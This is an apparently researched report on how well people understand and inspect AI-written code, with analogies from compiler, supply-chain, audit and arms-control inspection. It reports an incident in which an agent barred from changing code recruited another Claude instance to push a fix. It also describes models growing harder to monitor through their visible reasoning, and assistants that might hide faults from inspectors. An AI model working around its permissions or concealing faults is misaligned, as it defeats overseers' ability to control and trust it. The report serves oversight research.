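| Human comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 | 0.80 |
| Average lines per reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 | 732 |
| Human comments per reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 0.59 |

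For changes without detected AI use, the review rate stayed at about 80% throughout. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappears when projects are weighted by their number of active contributors instead of their number of changes. The gap probably comes from a few very busy projects.

People reviewed about half of the changes from bulk accounts in early 2024 but only a fifth in June 2026, while these accounts' share of all accepted changes grew from 4.7% to 15.2%. In projects that were active throughout the study, people still reviewed 44% of bulk changes in June 2026, so much of the drop comes from newer projects. The researchers defined bulk accounts by volume alone and did not check how much of their code AI had written.

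Human comments per thousand lines fell much more sharply than review rates. By June 2026, they were at 36% of the early 2024 level for AI-assisted changes and 46% for the rest. This looks like a collapse in attention, but most of it comes from changes getting longer. Reviewers wrote about a quarter fewer comments per reviewed change, while the average change grew by 65%, or by 111% with AI. Longer changes do need more reading, of course. At the careful rate of 200 lines an hour, 772 lines take almost four hours. (Generated files and a few enormous changes pull these averages up, so a typical change is shorter.)

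Even comments per change would be a weak measure of understanding. Reviewers may understand a clear, correct change and have nothing to say about it, or object to a variable's name without understanding the rest. *The Code Nobody Reads* (Osmani, 2026) cites a 2013 Microsoft study in which only 14% of 570 review comments were about defects. Automated reviewers may also now make routine remarks that people used to make. Many AI-written changes carry no trace of AI use, so the "no AI use detected" group is a poor control.

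People formally reviewed more than three quarters of changes from ordinary accounts, but commented on specific lines in only 20% to 26%. Reviewers therefore let at least half of these changes through without commenting on any line. Some may have read the code closely first, while others may have approved it without reading it. Bodkin and colleagues accept that such figures can't show whether people understand what they approve, and recommend using them only to decide where to look more closely.

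### What developers say they understand

Reviewers often say they don't fully understand the AI-written code they review. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that…*, reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe by LeadDev, which publishes material for engineering managers. Of these, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it. But 58% said they understand the intent of a change without understanding every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understand AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

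CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if people believe human reviewers can't cope. The 82% figure is more credible because it doesn't help the company's sales. The answers about understanding may even be too optimistic, since programmers in the experiments on AI-written code were about as confident when wrong as when right.

In the same survey, 68% said that reviewers don't consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny, and only 18% said that reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the rest of the system. Almost half (47%) said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that the same agents wrote, which makes it more likely that the review will miss the agents' own mistakes. Only 22% said their organisations track the defects that get past review, so most have little way of knowing how well their reviews work.

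Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, asked 17 developers how they supervise AI agents. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers did much of their supervision before there was any code to inspect. They set limits for the agent, planned the task with it, watched it work and then reviewed the result. Planning helps with inspection because a developer who has agreed on a design knows what the code should do, but someone still has to check whether the agent followed the plan.

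Developers studied by Dhanorkar and colleagues found it hard to review finished code, among other difficulties. One way they coped was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, which misses any defect that doesn't make a test fail. The researchers conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. The group was small, but the researchers deliberately picked heavy users of agents, most with at least seven years of programming experience. People with less experience probably find reviewing code harder.

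Even before AI, reviewers did not always read code closely. Beck recalls in *Party of One for Code Review* that hardly anyone carried out the formal inspections Fagan developed at IBM, because they were too much work. Instead, it became common to ask a colleague to take a look. Duerschmid's textbook page *Modern Code Review* describes research in which reviewers read from beginning to end mostly when a change had fewer than 175 lines. They read larger changes more selectively, and some started with the easy parts. AI has therefore added a great deal of code to a review process that was already selective.

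### What the laboratories say about reading code

No leading AI laboratory has published a measure of how well its staff understand the code that agents write for them, according to Bodkin and colleagues. The available evidence consists of remarks by individual employees and teams, which differ a good deal.

OpenAI's remarks about the human role in coding changed quickly. At a company event in December 2025, the host spoke of "keeping humans responsible for every line that ships". According to another OpenAI event page, the company's coding agent, Codex, was by then reviewing every internal change. Two months later, *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) described an internal product for which Codex wrote every line, including the tests. ZenML's summary of that account, *Zero Human-Written Code* (2026), adds that the team does no human code review and went from 3.5 to 70 changes per engineer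 per week. At that rate, an engineer who spent a 40-hour week only on review would have about 34 minutes per change.

Researchers at OpenAI describe something similar. Daniel Selsam helped develop the Lean proof checker before joining the company, and wrote about the dangers of future models in a *Personal Statement on AI Risk*. Bodkin and colleagues quote him as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also quote a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher, roon, who says that staff have no choice but to ask a second copy of the Astra model to read what the first has produced. Roon adds that people were still reading the code as recently as one or one and a half model generations earlier.

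These are two people's impressions, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures for the company's whole research organisation. By mid-August, agents there worked 3.1 workdays for every human workday. In more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, somebody stepped in at least once. So people are paying some attention, but stepping in can mean anything from spotting a subtle error in the code to telling the agent to try again after a crash. Bodkin and colleagues therefore don't accept such figures as evidence of understanding.

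Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), a March announcement, described review as a bottleneck and said that customers' developers were skimming many changes. In July, Cat Wu, a member of the team behind Claude Code, the company's coding agent, described how the team reviews its own code in Willison (2026), *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*. She said that a designated owner manually reviews every change to the most critical parts of the product, and that an AI reviewer increasingly does the whole review for the "outer layers".

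The team took more than six months to reach this point. People reviewed every change at first, then stopped reviewing changes to particular files once the AI reviewer was, in Wu's words, "catching 100% of the issues there". When a faulty change causes an incident, the team adds it to a set of test cases that future versions of the reviewer must pass. This is a sensible way to build trust, but the 100% figure can include only issues that somebody noticed.

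In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, writes that Claude produces about 80% of merged code and that engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. The company sorts its code by risk and reserves human review for "regulated or truly critical code". For the rest, several AI agents with narrow assignments review each change. Staff check a sample of the automated approvals, weighted toward risky ones. A new AI reviewer starts by making suggestions that people have to approve, and the security team tries to slip malicious changes past it.

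Clinton argues that narrow reviewers don't share biases and blind spots. That is too strong if they all run on Claude, since fresh sessions of one model often miss the same errors, and even models from different developers miss some of the same ones. Giving the reviewers different instructions may help, but somebody would have to measure how much. Having humans review a sample is a better safeguard against shared blind spots, at least for common faults that people can recognise.

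Clinton also describes a case where separation of duties failed. After a model upgrade, an agent that was allowed to diagnose incidents but not to change code contacted another Claude instance over the company's chat system and asked it to push a fix. A human reviewer stopped it. The agent was apparently trying to be useful, but it had found a way around the restriction, which its designers had applied only to its own permissions.

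Osmani, writing from inside Anthropic in September, says a person still approves what merges and decides how closely to look. That is hard to reconcile with Clinton's account of automated approvals, unless they are describing different parts of the company. Either way, human approval at Anthropic no longer implies that somebody has read the code. Anthropic's training course *AI in the PR review loop* tells engineers to judge whether a change does what it was planned to do and whether its risk is acceptable.

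Staff who don't read an agent's code could read the reasoning it writes as it works, but they learn less from it with newer models. Lindsey noted this of Claude and GPT-6 Astra, and in December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported the same trend among leading models in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. The institute also said that models have become better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked, and that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

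### Two rewrites that nobody could have read in time

Rewriting a program in another programming language used to be one of the riskiest projects in software. In 2026, engineers used AI agents to do it too quickly for anyone to read the code carefully.

Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how he moved Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines, and the move took 11 days, with Sumner supervising Claude. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), by the newsletter Engineer's Codex, reports that GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot coding agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer led most of that work, with a team's support.

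The table assumes that inspectors read 200 lines an hour for four hours a day, 220 days a year, and that the new version of Bun is about as long as the old one.

| | Bun | GitHub's Copilot agent |
|---|---|---|
| Lines | 535,000 | 800,000 |
| Time for one full reading | 2,675 hours | 4,000 hours |
| Working years for one inspector | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Inspectors needed to keep pace with the rewrite | about 60 | about 16 |

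Even at the upper limit of 500 lines an hour, one inspector would need more than a year for Bun and almost two for the Copilot agent. Inspecting GitHub's rewrite would also have cost more than writing it. The AI bill was about $120,000, while four and a half years of an inspector's time at $100,000 a year would cost $450,000.

A rewrite is easier to check without reading its code than most other large projects, because the old program shows what the new one should do. Engineers can run the old program's tests on the new one, or give both the same input and compare the results. Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team told Willison that rewrites have become a good idea for teams with a good test suite, and that the old code may be the only specification a team has. The Rust compiler also catches many memory errors, except in code that programmers mark as unsafe. Anthropic also used the new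 Bun internally before apparently beginning to ship Claude Code on it to all users in June.

These checks cover the behaviour that somebody tested or that many people used. They can miss a rare input on which the two versions differ, and comparing the versions won't reveal a fault that both contain. Running the checks also doesn't show anyone how the new code works. The people who wrote the old code at least knew the parts they had written, even though, as Shihipar pointed out, nobody knows every part of a large codebase.

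### Asking staff to explain their work

If people can't read everything, an organisation might at least test whether they understand what they are responsible for. Bodkin and colleagues propose doing this with comprehension audits, designed mainly for AI laboratories:

1. Independent auditors choose a contribution, such as an experiment, a new dataset or a change to how the company trains its models. It may include hundreds of smaller changes.
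2. They study its code, results and history without telling the people responsible.
3. At short notice, they call those people to a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. Staff may use AI tools to find and display material but have to answer in their own words.
4. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass with required improvements, or a failure.
5. After a failure, the company pauses any release that depends on the contribution until the staff can show that they understand it. Repeated failures cost the whole unit its permission to release anything, and the company has to withdraw affected releases.

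Staff pass if, for each important question, at least one of them can answer it adequately. How much they have to know depends on the subject.

| Tier | What the staff have to show | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Thorough understanding | Design, how the software behaves, how they carried out the work |
| Familiarity | Good familiarity and appropriate care | Main findings, analysis of the results |
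| Limited | No more than experts in the field generally know | The inside of the AI model, root causes of its behaviour |

The paper gives an invented example of a team that fails. The team has built a tool that tests many versions of a model and automatically passes the best one to colleagues. AI agents wrote about 70% of the code, and people reviewed every change. The team leader explains the design well. When an auditor asks what happens if a test run stops early, the leader says the tool leaves that run out of the ranking. The code actually fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. Nobody in the room knows whether that has ever happened.

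In a second invented example, an engineer reruns a suspicious test, reports only the new result and can't justify discarding the first one. This case passes the audit because the engineer understands what was done and can see the mistake when the auditors point it out. Comprehension audits therefore test whether the responsible people know the work well enough to have a chance of recognising a fault. They don't directly measure whether the work is correct.

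Auditors can examine only a sample. The next table shows Bodkin and colleagues' calculations of how many randomly chosen audits are needed for a given chance of finding at least one failure.

| Share of contributions that would fail | 50% chance | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

This is the usual detection formula, assuming auditors recognize every team that lacks understanding. If they recognized only half of those teams, 17 audits would have about a 90% chance, instead of 99%, of exposing a failure rate of 25%. Even with perfect auditors, a laboratory in which 5% of contributions would fail has a 42% chance of passing all 17 audits. To find a single important project that nobody understands, auditors would have to choose projects by risk.

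The audits might also affect work that the auditors never sample, because staff who know they could be audited at any time have a reason to understand what they approve. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully.

The most obvious way for staff to cheat on the audit is to study the code as soon as the invitation arrives. Short notice and unplanned follow-up questions make this harder. Auditors are also to give credit only for what staff understood when they approved the work, though this may be difficult to establish. But a team that crams successfully will understand its project afterwards, so cheating would partly achieve the audit's purpose.

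Companies may also blame individuals for systems that no individual could control. The proposal makes understanding these systems a shared responsibility and forbids any effect on performance reviews. This protects people formally, but their colleagues will still know whose project delayed a release.

The auditors' independence is harder to secure. Auditors might depend on the laboratory they audit for income or continued access, and competing laboratories might weaken the standards. Bodkin and colleagues want governments to make the audits compulsory and stop companies from choosing their own auditors. They concede that few organisations can do this work now, and that those few rely on a handful of laboratories to cooperate voluntarily.

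The paper responds to the objection that capable AI reviewers make the whole exercise unnecessary. It argues that nobody has shown AI review to be an adequate substitute, so people should keep the responsibility until someone makes a strong case that it is safe to give it up. That is a sensible burden of proof, but it doesn't show that audited humans would catch the faults that AI reviewers miss, and the experiments on human reviewers give little reason to assume they would.

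Nobody has yet reported a pilot of these audits. Bodkin and colleagues suggest one with 22 audits over three months, which would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the laboratory's, or about 45 and 7 hours per audit. One aim would be to find out whether two auditors who grade separately agree at least 90% of the time. If the pilot found no gaps in staff's understanding of their work, that could mean either that there are none or that the audits miss them.

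### Whether people still need to read every line

Addy Osmani used to advise programmers to review every line of AI-written code. He now thinks this is unnecessary, though he discloses that he helps build an AI coding tool. In his view, every change still needs some review and a person who takes responsibility for shipping it, but careful human reading is no longer the only way to review it, or always the best. Programmers don't read the output of older code generators because those generators are predictable enough to be certified. A language model can give a different answer each time, so he argues that trust has to come from the checks around it. How soon a team can stop reading the code depends on how hard it is to check the code without reading it and how hard it is to undo a failure that the checks miss.

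Willison (2026), who works with coding agents, writes that looking over every line was never the most effective way to validate a change. Willison also quotes an October article on how the Claude Code team reviews code, in which Osmani and two colleagues call the question of whether a human read the code "an imprecise proxy" for what could go wrong and which check would catch it.

The evidence doesn't clearly show that AI can replace human reviewers. Osmani cites an Anthropic analysis in which automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, and he takes this as a sign of how much careful people miss. But the analysis includes only bugs that people missed, since those caught in review never became incidents, so it can't show which reviewer is better overall. Automated review would also have missed the other two thirds. The analysis is best read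 as evidence that the two together catch more bugs than people alone, which supports adding AI review but not, by itself, removing human review.

Osmani acknowledges that review has purposes besides finding bugs. The programmer Armin Ronacher argues that having to read a colleague's code and ask about it was slow but spread a common understanding of how the system worked. If agents remove the need for those conversations, a team may gradually lose that understanding even if every change is fine. The open-source maintainer who writes the newsletter Adventures in Nodeland uses AI to work faster but insists that judgement and accountability can't be outsourced. In the LeadDev survey, respondents considered a hypothetical case in which one agent writes code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Kerner reports that almost half held the person who had requested the change accountable,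 and only 14% the person who had approved it.

The two positions are closer than they seem. Comprehension audits don't require anyone to read every line, and Osmani wants a responsible person behind every change. The two sides disagree about whether someone can be responsible for code they don't understand. Bodkin and colleagues call approval without comprehension meaningless, while Osmani thinks good checks and an easy way to undo the change can be enough.

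Osmani says in *Agentic Code Review* that how much review a change needs depends almost entirely on how much damage it could do. This approach works well when people can quickly notice a failure, such as a broken button on a website, and reverse it. The head of CodeRabbit agrees with Osmani. Most of CodeRabbit's low-risk changes ship without human review, but he recommends sending changes to payments, access rules or database structure to an engineer who knows that area.

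A silent defect is harder to fit into this scheme, because nobody can undo a failure they haven't noticed. The problem is especially serious in AI research, where a flaw in the code that trains a model can end up in the model itself. The flaw may be impossible to detect there, and fixing it can mean training the model again. By Osmani's two tests, people should be slow to stop reading this code, yet Selsam and roon say that people doing this kind of work have largely stopped reading it.

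## Case reports: inspecting supply chains and organisations

People can read and understand every line of an AI-written program and still approve something harmful, because the program that runs may not match the code they read. Inspectors in older fields face other forms of this problem. They may never see what they are inspecting, the party under inspection may have written the records, or someone else may have built the inspectors' tools.

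### A compiler that hides its own changes

Programmers write source code, which people can read. A program called a compiler translates it into a binary file, which the computer runs and hardly anyone reads. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) showed that a binary can contain a hidden change even if all the source code is clean.

Ken Thompson, who had helped create the Unix operating system, started from the fact that a compiler's binary can contain information that is no longer in its source code. Programmers often write a compiler in the same language that it translates. Suppose they want to add a symbol for the vertical tab, which is character number 11. They write 11 into the compiler's source and compile it. The new binary can translate the symbol, so they can replace the number in the source with the symbol itself. Every later binary gets the number from the binary that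 compiled it, because the source no longer contains it.

Thompson hid an attack in the same way. He altered the C compiler so that, whenever it compiled Unix's login program, it added a second password that he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed the change, so he added a second one that detected when the compiler was compiling its own source and inserted both changes into the new binary. He could then delete them from the source, and compiling the clean source with the altered compiler would still produce an altered compiler.

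Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people who use untrusted code, and suggested that trusting the people who wrote it may matter more. Accounts differ on whether anyone detected his attack. Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, writes that Thompson successfully tried it on another group at Bell Labs, who never detected it. According to *Trusting Trust*, a page of personal notes, somebody did notice it from the size of the compiler's file, which grew by one byte each time the compiler compiled itself.

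### Checking one compiler with another

David Wheeler's paper describes a way to detect such attacks, based on an idea that Henry Spencer posted in 1998. Suppose an inspector has a suspect compiler, A, the source code that supposedly produced it, and a separately made compiler, T.

1. Compile the source with A. The result should be identical to A. If it isn't, the inspector has to find out why before going on.
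2. Compile the source with T to get a new compiler, B. Its file will look different from A's, because T translates differently, but B should do what the source says.
3. Compile the source again, this time with B, to get C.
4. Compare C with A, bit for bit.

If A contains no hidden change, A and B are two translations of the same source, so they should produce the same output from the same input. A turns the source into A, so B should too, and C will match A. If A does contain a hidden change, that change can't get into C, because the inspector never runs A in steps 2 and 3, so C will differ from A.

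The method requires T to interpret the source in the same way as A does. The compiler that the source describes must always give the same output for the same input, and the inspector must use the same settings each time. The machine that makes the comparison must also be trustworthy. T may contain other hidden changes, as long as none would affect this source in the same way as A's. To go undetected, an attacker would therefore have had to tamper with both compilers. Wheeler suggests making this harder by choosing a T from long before A existed, preferably from the original disks, or by running it on a different type of computer.

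Separately written programs often share mistakes, which limits how much people gain by taking a majority vote of their outputs. Wheeler's method suffers less from this, because an honest mistake in T normally makes the files differ. This gives the inspector a false alarm to investigate, which is better than a false all-clear. T can also be very slow, since it needs to compile only one program.

A match shows that the source code accurately describes the binary, but the source can still contain faults or malicious code that nobody has noticed. Wheeler also warns about attacks that appear in only one version of the source. An attacker could add malicious code to version 2 of a compiler and delete it from version 3. If the developers build version 3 with version 2, the attack survives in the binary, and someone who compares the source of versions 1 and 3 will not find it. Reviewers have to examine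 every change between versions or repeat the double compilation for each release. This matters for AI-written software because reviewers who are short of time may look only at the finished version.

Wheeler demonstrated the method on the Tiny C Compiler, with the widely used compiler gcc as T. He found no public evidence that anyone had done it before, and quoted a 2004 message from a gcc mailing list: "I guess we all sorta hope someone else is doing it." Not everyone needs to run the check, because one trusted organisation could run it and publish digital fingerprints of the files that pass. Anyone who distrusts that organisation could ask another.

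### The half second that exposed xz

In 2024, an attack on xz, a free compression tool that many Linux systems include, exploited a gap between what people could read and what they installed. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* recounts that Lasse Collin had maintained xz alone for years in his own time. The attackers gained his trust and the right to publish releases, then hid a backdoor in xz that let them run commands on some systems without logging in.

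Someone who browsed xz's public source code would have seen nothing obviously wrong. Most of the malicious material looked like test data files, and only the packages that people downloaded contained everything needed to activate it. Building xz from the public source and comparing the result with the official package could have shown a difference. But release packages often contain extra files for harmless reasons, so someone would still have had to recognise that this difference mattered.

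Andres Freund, a software developer, found the xz backdoor because logins on his computer had become slow. In his report to the oss-sec mailing list, he described a command that took about 0.5 seconds with the backdoor active and about 0.01 seconds without it, and wrote that he was not a security researcher. The report became public on 29 March 2024, about a month after the first affected release. The backdoor had reached some test versions of Linux and one regularly updated distribution, openSUSE Tumbleweed, but LWN thought people had probably caught it before anyone could use it. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, nobody seems to have discovered a serious supply-chain attack on popular open-source software before this one.

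Freund found the backdoor by measuring results, after people reading the source had missed it. Measurements are most useful when an attacker hasn't thought of them, and a better-written backdoor might not have slowed anything down. Freund also needed the curiosity to investigate a half-second delay and the access to trace it into a component he hadn't written. Users of a closed product could have noticed the same delay but would have found it much harder to trace.

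### The PHP flaw that auditors filed as a crash

PHP is the programming language behind roughly seven in ten websites. In October 2026, the PHP project released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that affected every version since 2012. Two years earlier, professional auditors had examined the part of the code that contained the flaws.

The security firm Quarkslab carried out that audit in 2024. According to The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025), the budget limited the audit to the most critical parts of the code. heise online's *PHP security check uncovers critical vulnerabilities* reports that the auditors found 27 vulnerabilities but rated the code positively overall.

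Mihail Kirov, one of the five auditors, gives a frank account of the audit in Tolmo's *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them*, on the blog of the security company where he now works. Over 57 days, the auditors read code line by line and tested it by hand. They found two problems closely related to the flaws discovered later, and could reliably trigger a crash. They suspected the crash pointed to a more serious problem, but reported it as a way to knock a website offline. A related attack could in fact take over the server.

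The auditors' test server, a type named in the audit's scope, shut down the affected process as soon as it crashed, so they never saw the more serious damage. They tried to find out how reliably an attacker could cause the crash, but did not investigate what it left behind. In 2026, Kirov returned to the old test. Small changes to its input were enough to cause the more serious damage, but only on another common type of server. If the auditors had changed only the input, they would have seen the same harmless crash and been more confident in the same wrong verdict. They had almost no chance of recognising the danger on their own server, however often they repeated the test.

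In 2024, a developer fixing another of Quarkslab's findings saw the first signs of the deeper problem. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains why this didn't lead to a prompt fix. Every proposed repair risked breaking other software or creating new problems, nobody had a working attack, and the security team made decisions by consensus. Work stalled and restarted over months, in what the Foundation calls "a structural failure". An inspection can therefore find a fault without making anyone safer, especially if the inspectors can't show how much damage the fault could do.

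AI-assisted auditors provided that demonstration in 2026. The security firm Calif began its audit on 30 July and reported a working attack on 11 August. OpenAI reported the same underlying fault that day, and the security company Wiz reported another way to exploit it on 24 August. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Wiz used the same model alongside Google's Gemini 4 Argon and its own tool, so the teams' methods were not fully independent. Calif said that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model, and that no model could find all bugs from simple prompts.

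PHP's developers could check a model's claim of danger by reproducing the attack. But the security team also has to spend time on reports that are invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. Between 1 July and mid-October, it dealt with more than 100 of these and published 15 vulnerabilities. Daubois (2026) says in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that the team doesn't judge a report until a member has read it and tried to reproduce it.

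The discoveries don't show what share of PHP's serious flaws the AI-assisted auditors found. The Foundation had PHP scanned with Anthropic's Claude Mythos earlier in the year, but it credits the later reports with making the full danger clear. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP's developers fixed seven more critical flaws in November, including one left over from an incomplete fix in October.

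### Chips that engineers measure without understanding

Hardware engineers can sometimes use a design without understanding it. In 2024, Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton and colleagues in India published radio chip layouts that an AI system had helped design. Many of the metal structures in these layouts look almost random. Sengupta said that people cannot really understand them, but that they can work better than conventional designs. The researchers had chips manufactured and measured their performance.

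Measurement is unusually informative for the metal structures because they respond in proportion to the signal's strength. Once engineers have measured the response at each frequency in a range, they can calculate how the structure will respond to any combination of signals in that range, even if they don't know why its shape works.

Most programs offer no such shortcut. A program that handles a million payments correctly may still fail on the next one if it contains a special case for that customer. Even in hardware, the shortcut doesn't show how a chip behaves at unmeasured frequencies or as it ages, and transistors do not always respond in proportion to their input. A chip with memory and its own software can contain special cases too. An inspector can therefore rely on measurements to the extent that something independent of the designer, such as physics, limits how the product can behave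 between measurements.

### How findings vary with the factory auditor

Big brands send auditors to their suppliers' factories to look for child labour, locked fire exits and other violations of the brands' standards. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits, which one large auditing firm carried out at nearly 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. They compared audits of the same factory over time and allowed for other differences, such as the number of auditors. Auditors reported an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

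| What was different about the audit | Violations reported |
|---|---|
| A team member had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer |
| The team's best-trained member had taken one more course | 2% more |
| The team was all women, instead of all men | 6% more |
| The team included both men and women, instead of only men | 7% more |
| The audit was unannounced | No clear difference |

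Experience helped too, though each extra year helped less than the one before. Graduate education had no clear effect. The auditing firm chose teams mainly by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader, so it's unlikely that better teams went to worse factories. The reason for the payment effect is less certain, because who paid was not assigned at random.

Returning auditors may look mainly where they found problems last time, or may have become friendly with the managers. An AI reviewer that starts from its notes on an earlier version could also focus on past problem areas, which is a reason to begin some reviews without the notes. The payment effect is a reason to be wary of letting an AI developer choose and pay its own auditors.

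These percentages are small, but they measure only the differences between auditors, so they leave out anything that every auditor misses. Short and colleagues mention a factory in Pakistan that passed an audit in 2012, weeks before a fire there killed hundreds of workers. Locked exits and barred windows, which clearly violated the standard, trapped some of them. An auditor needs no special knowledge to recognise a locked fire exit, but has to see it on an ordinary working day, because a factory that expects visitors can unlock it.

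### What auditors learn from a company's own records

Financial auditors work mostly with records that the company gives them. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) regularly asks its members how organisations discovered frauds by their own staff and managers. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, internal audits 15%, management reviews 13% and external audits only about 2%.

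External auditors mainly judge whether a company's accounts are right in all important respects, and many frauds are too small to affect that judgement. Somebody else may also discover a fraud before the annual audit. The figures therefore don't mean that external auditors overlook 98% of frauds. The survey does show that organisations learn about most known frauds by means other than external audits, but it can't give a detection rate for any method because it leaves out frauds that nobody discovered.

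Fraud is hard to find partly because culprits falsify records. In 39% of the cases, they created false physical documents, and in 33% they altered genuine ones. Only 11% of the frauds involved no concealment. An auditor who checks that an invoice matches the accounts will learn little if the same person made up both.

Employees supplied more than half of the tips (55%) and so helped to expose nearly a quarter of all the frauds in the survey. They usually don't have an auditor's training, but they see what happens when no auditor is there. Even so, ACFE found that the typical fraud lasted a year before anyone discovered it.

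The collapse of Wirecard, a German payments company, shows what can happen when auditors don't confirm records at their source. In June 2020, Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion it had reported as cash in trustee accounts probably didn't exist. The Financial Times reported that its auditor, EY, had for years relied on documents from the company and a trustee instead of asking a Singapore bank directly about money it supposedly held. Two banks in the Philippines, where the money had supposedly moved later, said documents in their name were false.

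Christiano used whether an account really holds the money shown on its bank statement as an example of a fact that is hard to check. At Wirecard, the auditor could have checked this by asking the bank. An auditor who does so should find the bank's contact details independently, because a forger can supply both a false letter and the address of someone who will vouch for it.

### Equipment that the other side could have altered

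Arms inspectors have an even harder problem with access. To confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead, they want to measure its radiation. Detailed measurements could reveal secrets about its design, so the host country won't let them see the data. One solution is a device that takes the measurement and shows only a green or red light.

The host then has reason to worry that the device might secretly store the measurements, and the inspectors have reason to worry that the host might have altered it to show green for a fake warhead. If the inspectors bring the device, the host will insist on examining it first, and may never give it back once it has been near a warhead. So the inspectors can't count on being able to take the device apart after using it.

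Researchers from Britain and Norway, among others, have worked on a remedy that uses random choice. The two sides prepare several copies of the device. The inspectors pick one at random for the measurement, so the host can't know in advance which copy they will use, and they take others apart to look for alterations.

Suppose there are ten copies, and the inspectors use one and take the other nine apart. If they always recognise an altered copy, the host does best to alter only one and hope they pick that one to use, which gives a 10% chance of success. Altering two or more would guarantee discovery, because at least one would be among the nine. The next table shows what happens if the inspectors sometimes miss alterations, assuming that they notice each altered copy independently.

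| Chance of recognising an altered copy | Number of copies the host should alter | Host's chance of cheating successfully |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 10% |
| 40% | 2 | 12% |
| 10% | 9 or 10 | 39% |
| 0% | 10 | 100% |

Inspectors who recognise only 40% of altered copies do almost as well as perfect ones, because the host takes an extra risk with every copy it alters. But this result depends heavily on the assumption that the inspectors' chance of recognising one altered copy is independent of whether they recognise the others. An average of 40% can again include kinds of alteration that the inspectors never recognise, and a host that made one of those to all ten copies would succeed every time.

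### Borrowing an AI assistant from the company under inspection

An inspector who uses an AI company's own model to inspect that company's work is in a similar position. The company could have trained the model to overlook certain faults, or the model might overlook them without anyone intending it.

Some parts of the problem are easier with software. Arms inspectors need to choose devices at random partly because two that look the same may differ inside. Anyone can compare two copies of a model exactly, so a digital fingerprint shows whether the copy the inspector tested is the one in use. The inspector can also run the model on a separate computer, where the company can't swap it for another, and can test as many copies as needed without using any up.

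Taking the assistant apart is much harder. Engineers who open a simple radiation detector know what each component should do, but nobody can yet read a large neural network well enough to rule out a hidden tendency. All copies of the model are also identical, so a company that cheated would in effect alter every one. Picking a copy at random therefore leaves inspectors in a situation close to the one in the bottom row of the table.

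Inspectors can make better use of random choice by applying it to the AI assistant's answers. Suppose an assistant examines 1,000 items and hides faults in five of them. Once its answers are final, the inspectors choose 100 items at random and examine them thoroughly without its help. Their sample has about a 41% chance of including at least one of the five. The assistant can't be honest only about the items that people will check, because nobody has chosen them yet. Checking 450 items raises the chance to about 95%, but the assistant then saves much less work. The inspectors also still have to recognise a hidden fault when they see it.

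An outside group could in principle adapt Wheeler's method to AI models. If a developer published the data and code that supposedly produced a model, the group could repeat the training on separate equipment and compare the results bit for bit. This would be extremely expensive for a leading model, and it would work only if the training gave exactly the same result each time. A match would show that the developer had described the training accurately. People would still have to find out whether that training had produced a trustworthy assistant, just as a compiler that passes Wheeler's test can still have faults in its source code.

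Using a second assistant from another developer is more practical, but it gives weaker evidence than a second compiler. Two uncompromised compilers should lead to identical files, so any difference needs an explanation, whereas honest AI reviewers often disagree and can also agree because they share a mistake.

### If AI agents ran the organisation

All these inspections were of organisations run by people, so any conclusions about organisations run largely by AI agents are inferences. Some differences could help inspectors. Agents can leave complete logs of their messages and decisions, which human managers rarely do. Inspectors could also put a saved copy of an agent in an invented situation and see what it does, as long as it doesn't recognise the test.

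If agents can write or edit logs, the logs are still records made by the inspected party. Somebody else should therefore control the logging software, and an inspector should compare the logs with outside evidence. Suppose AI agents run a supply chain and report that 20,000 deliveries arrived last year. An inspector could pick 59 of them at random, find the customers' contact details independently and ask whether the goods came. If 5% of the reported deliveries were false, the sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one false delivery. The inspector wouldn't need to understand how the agents plan. This check wouldn't work if the customers were also AI agents that had agreed on a story with the supplier, or if the fault were something customers can't see, such as a dangerous dependence on one port.

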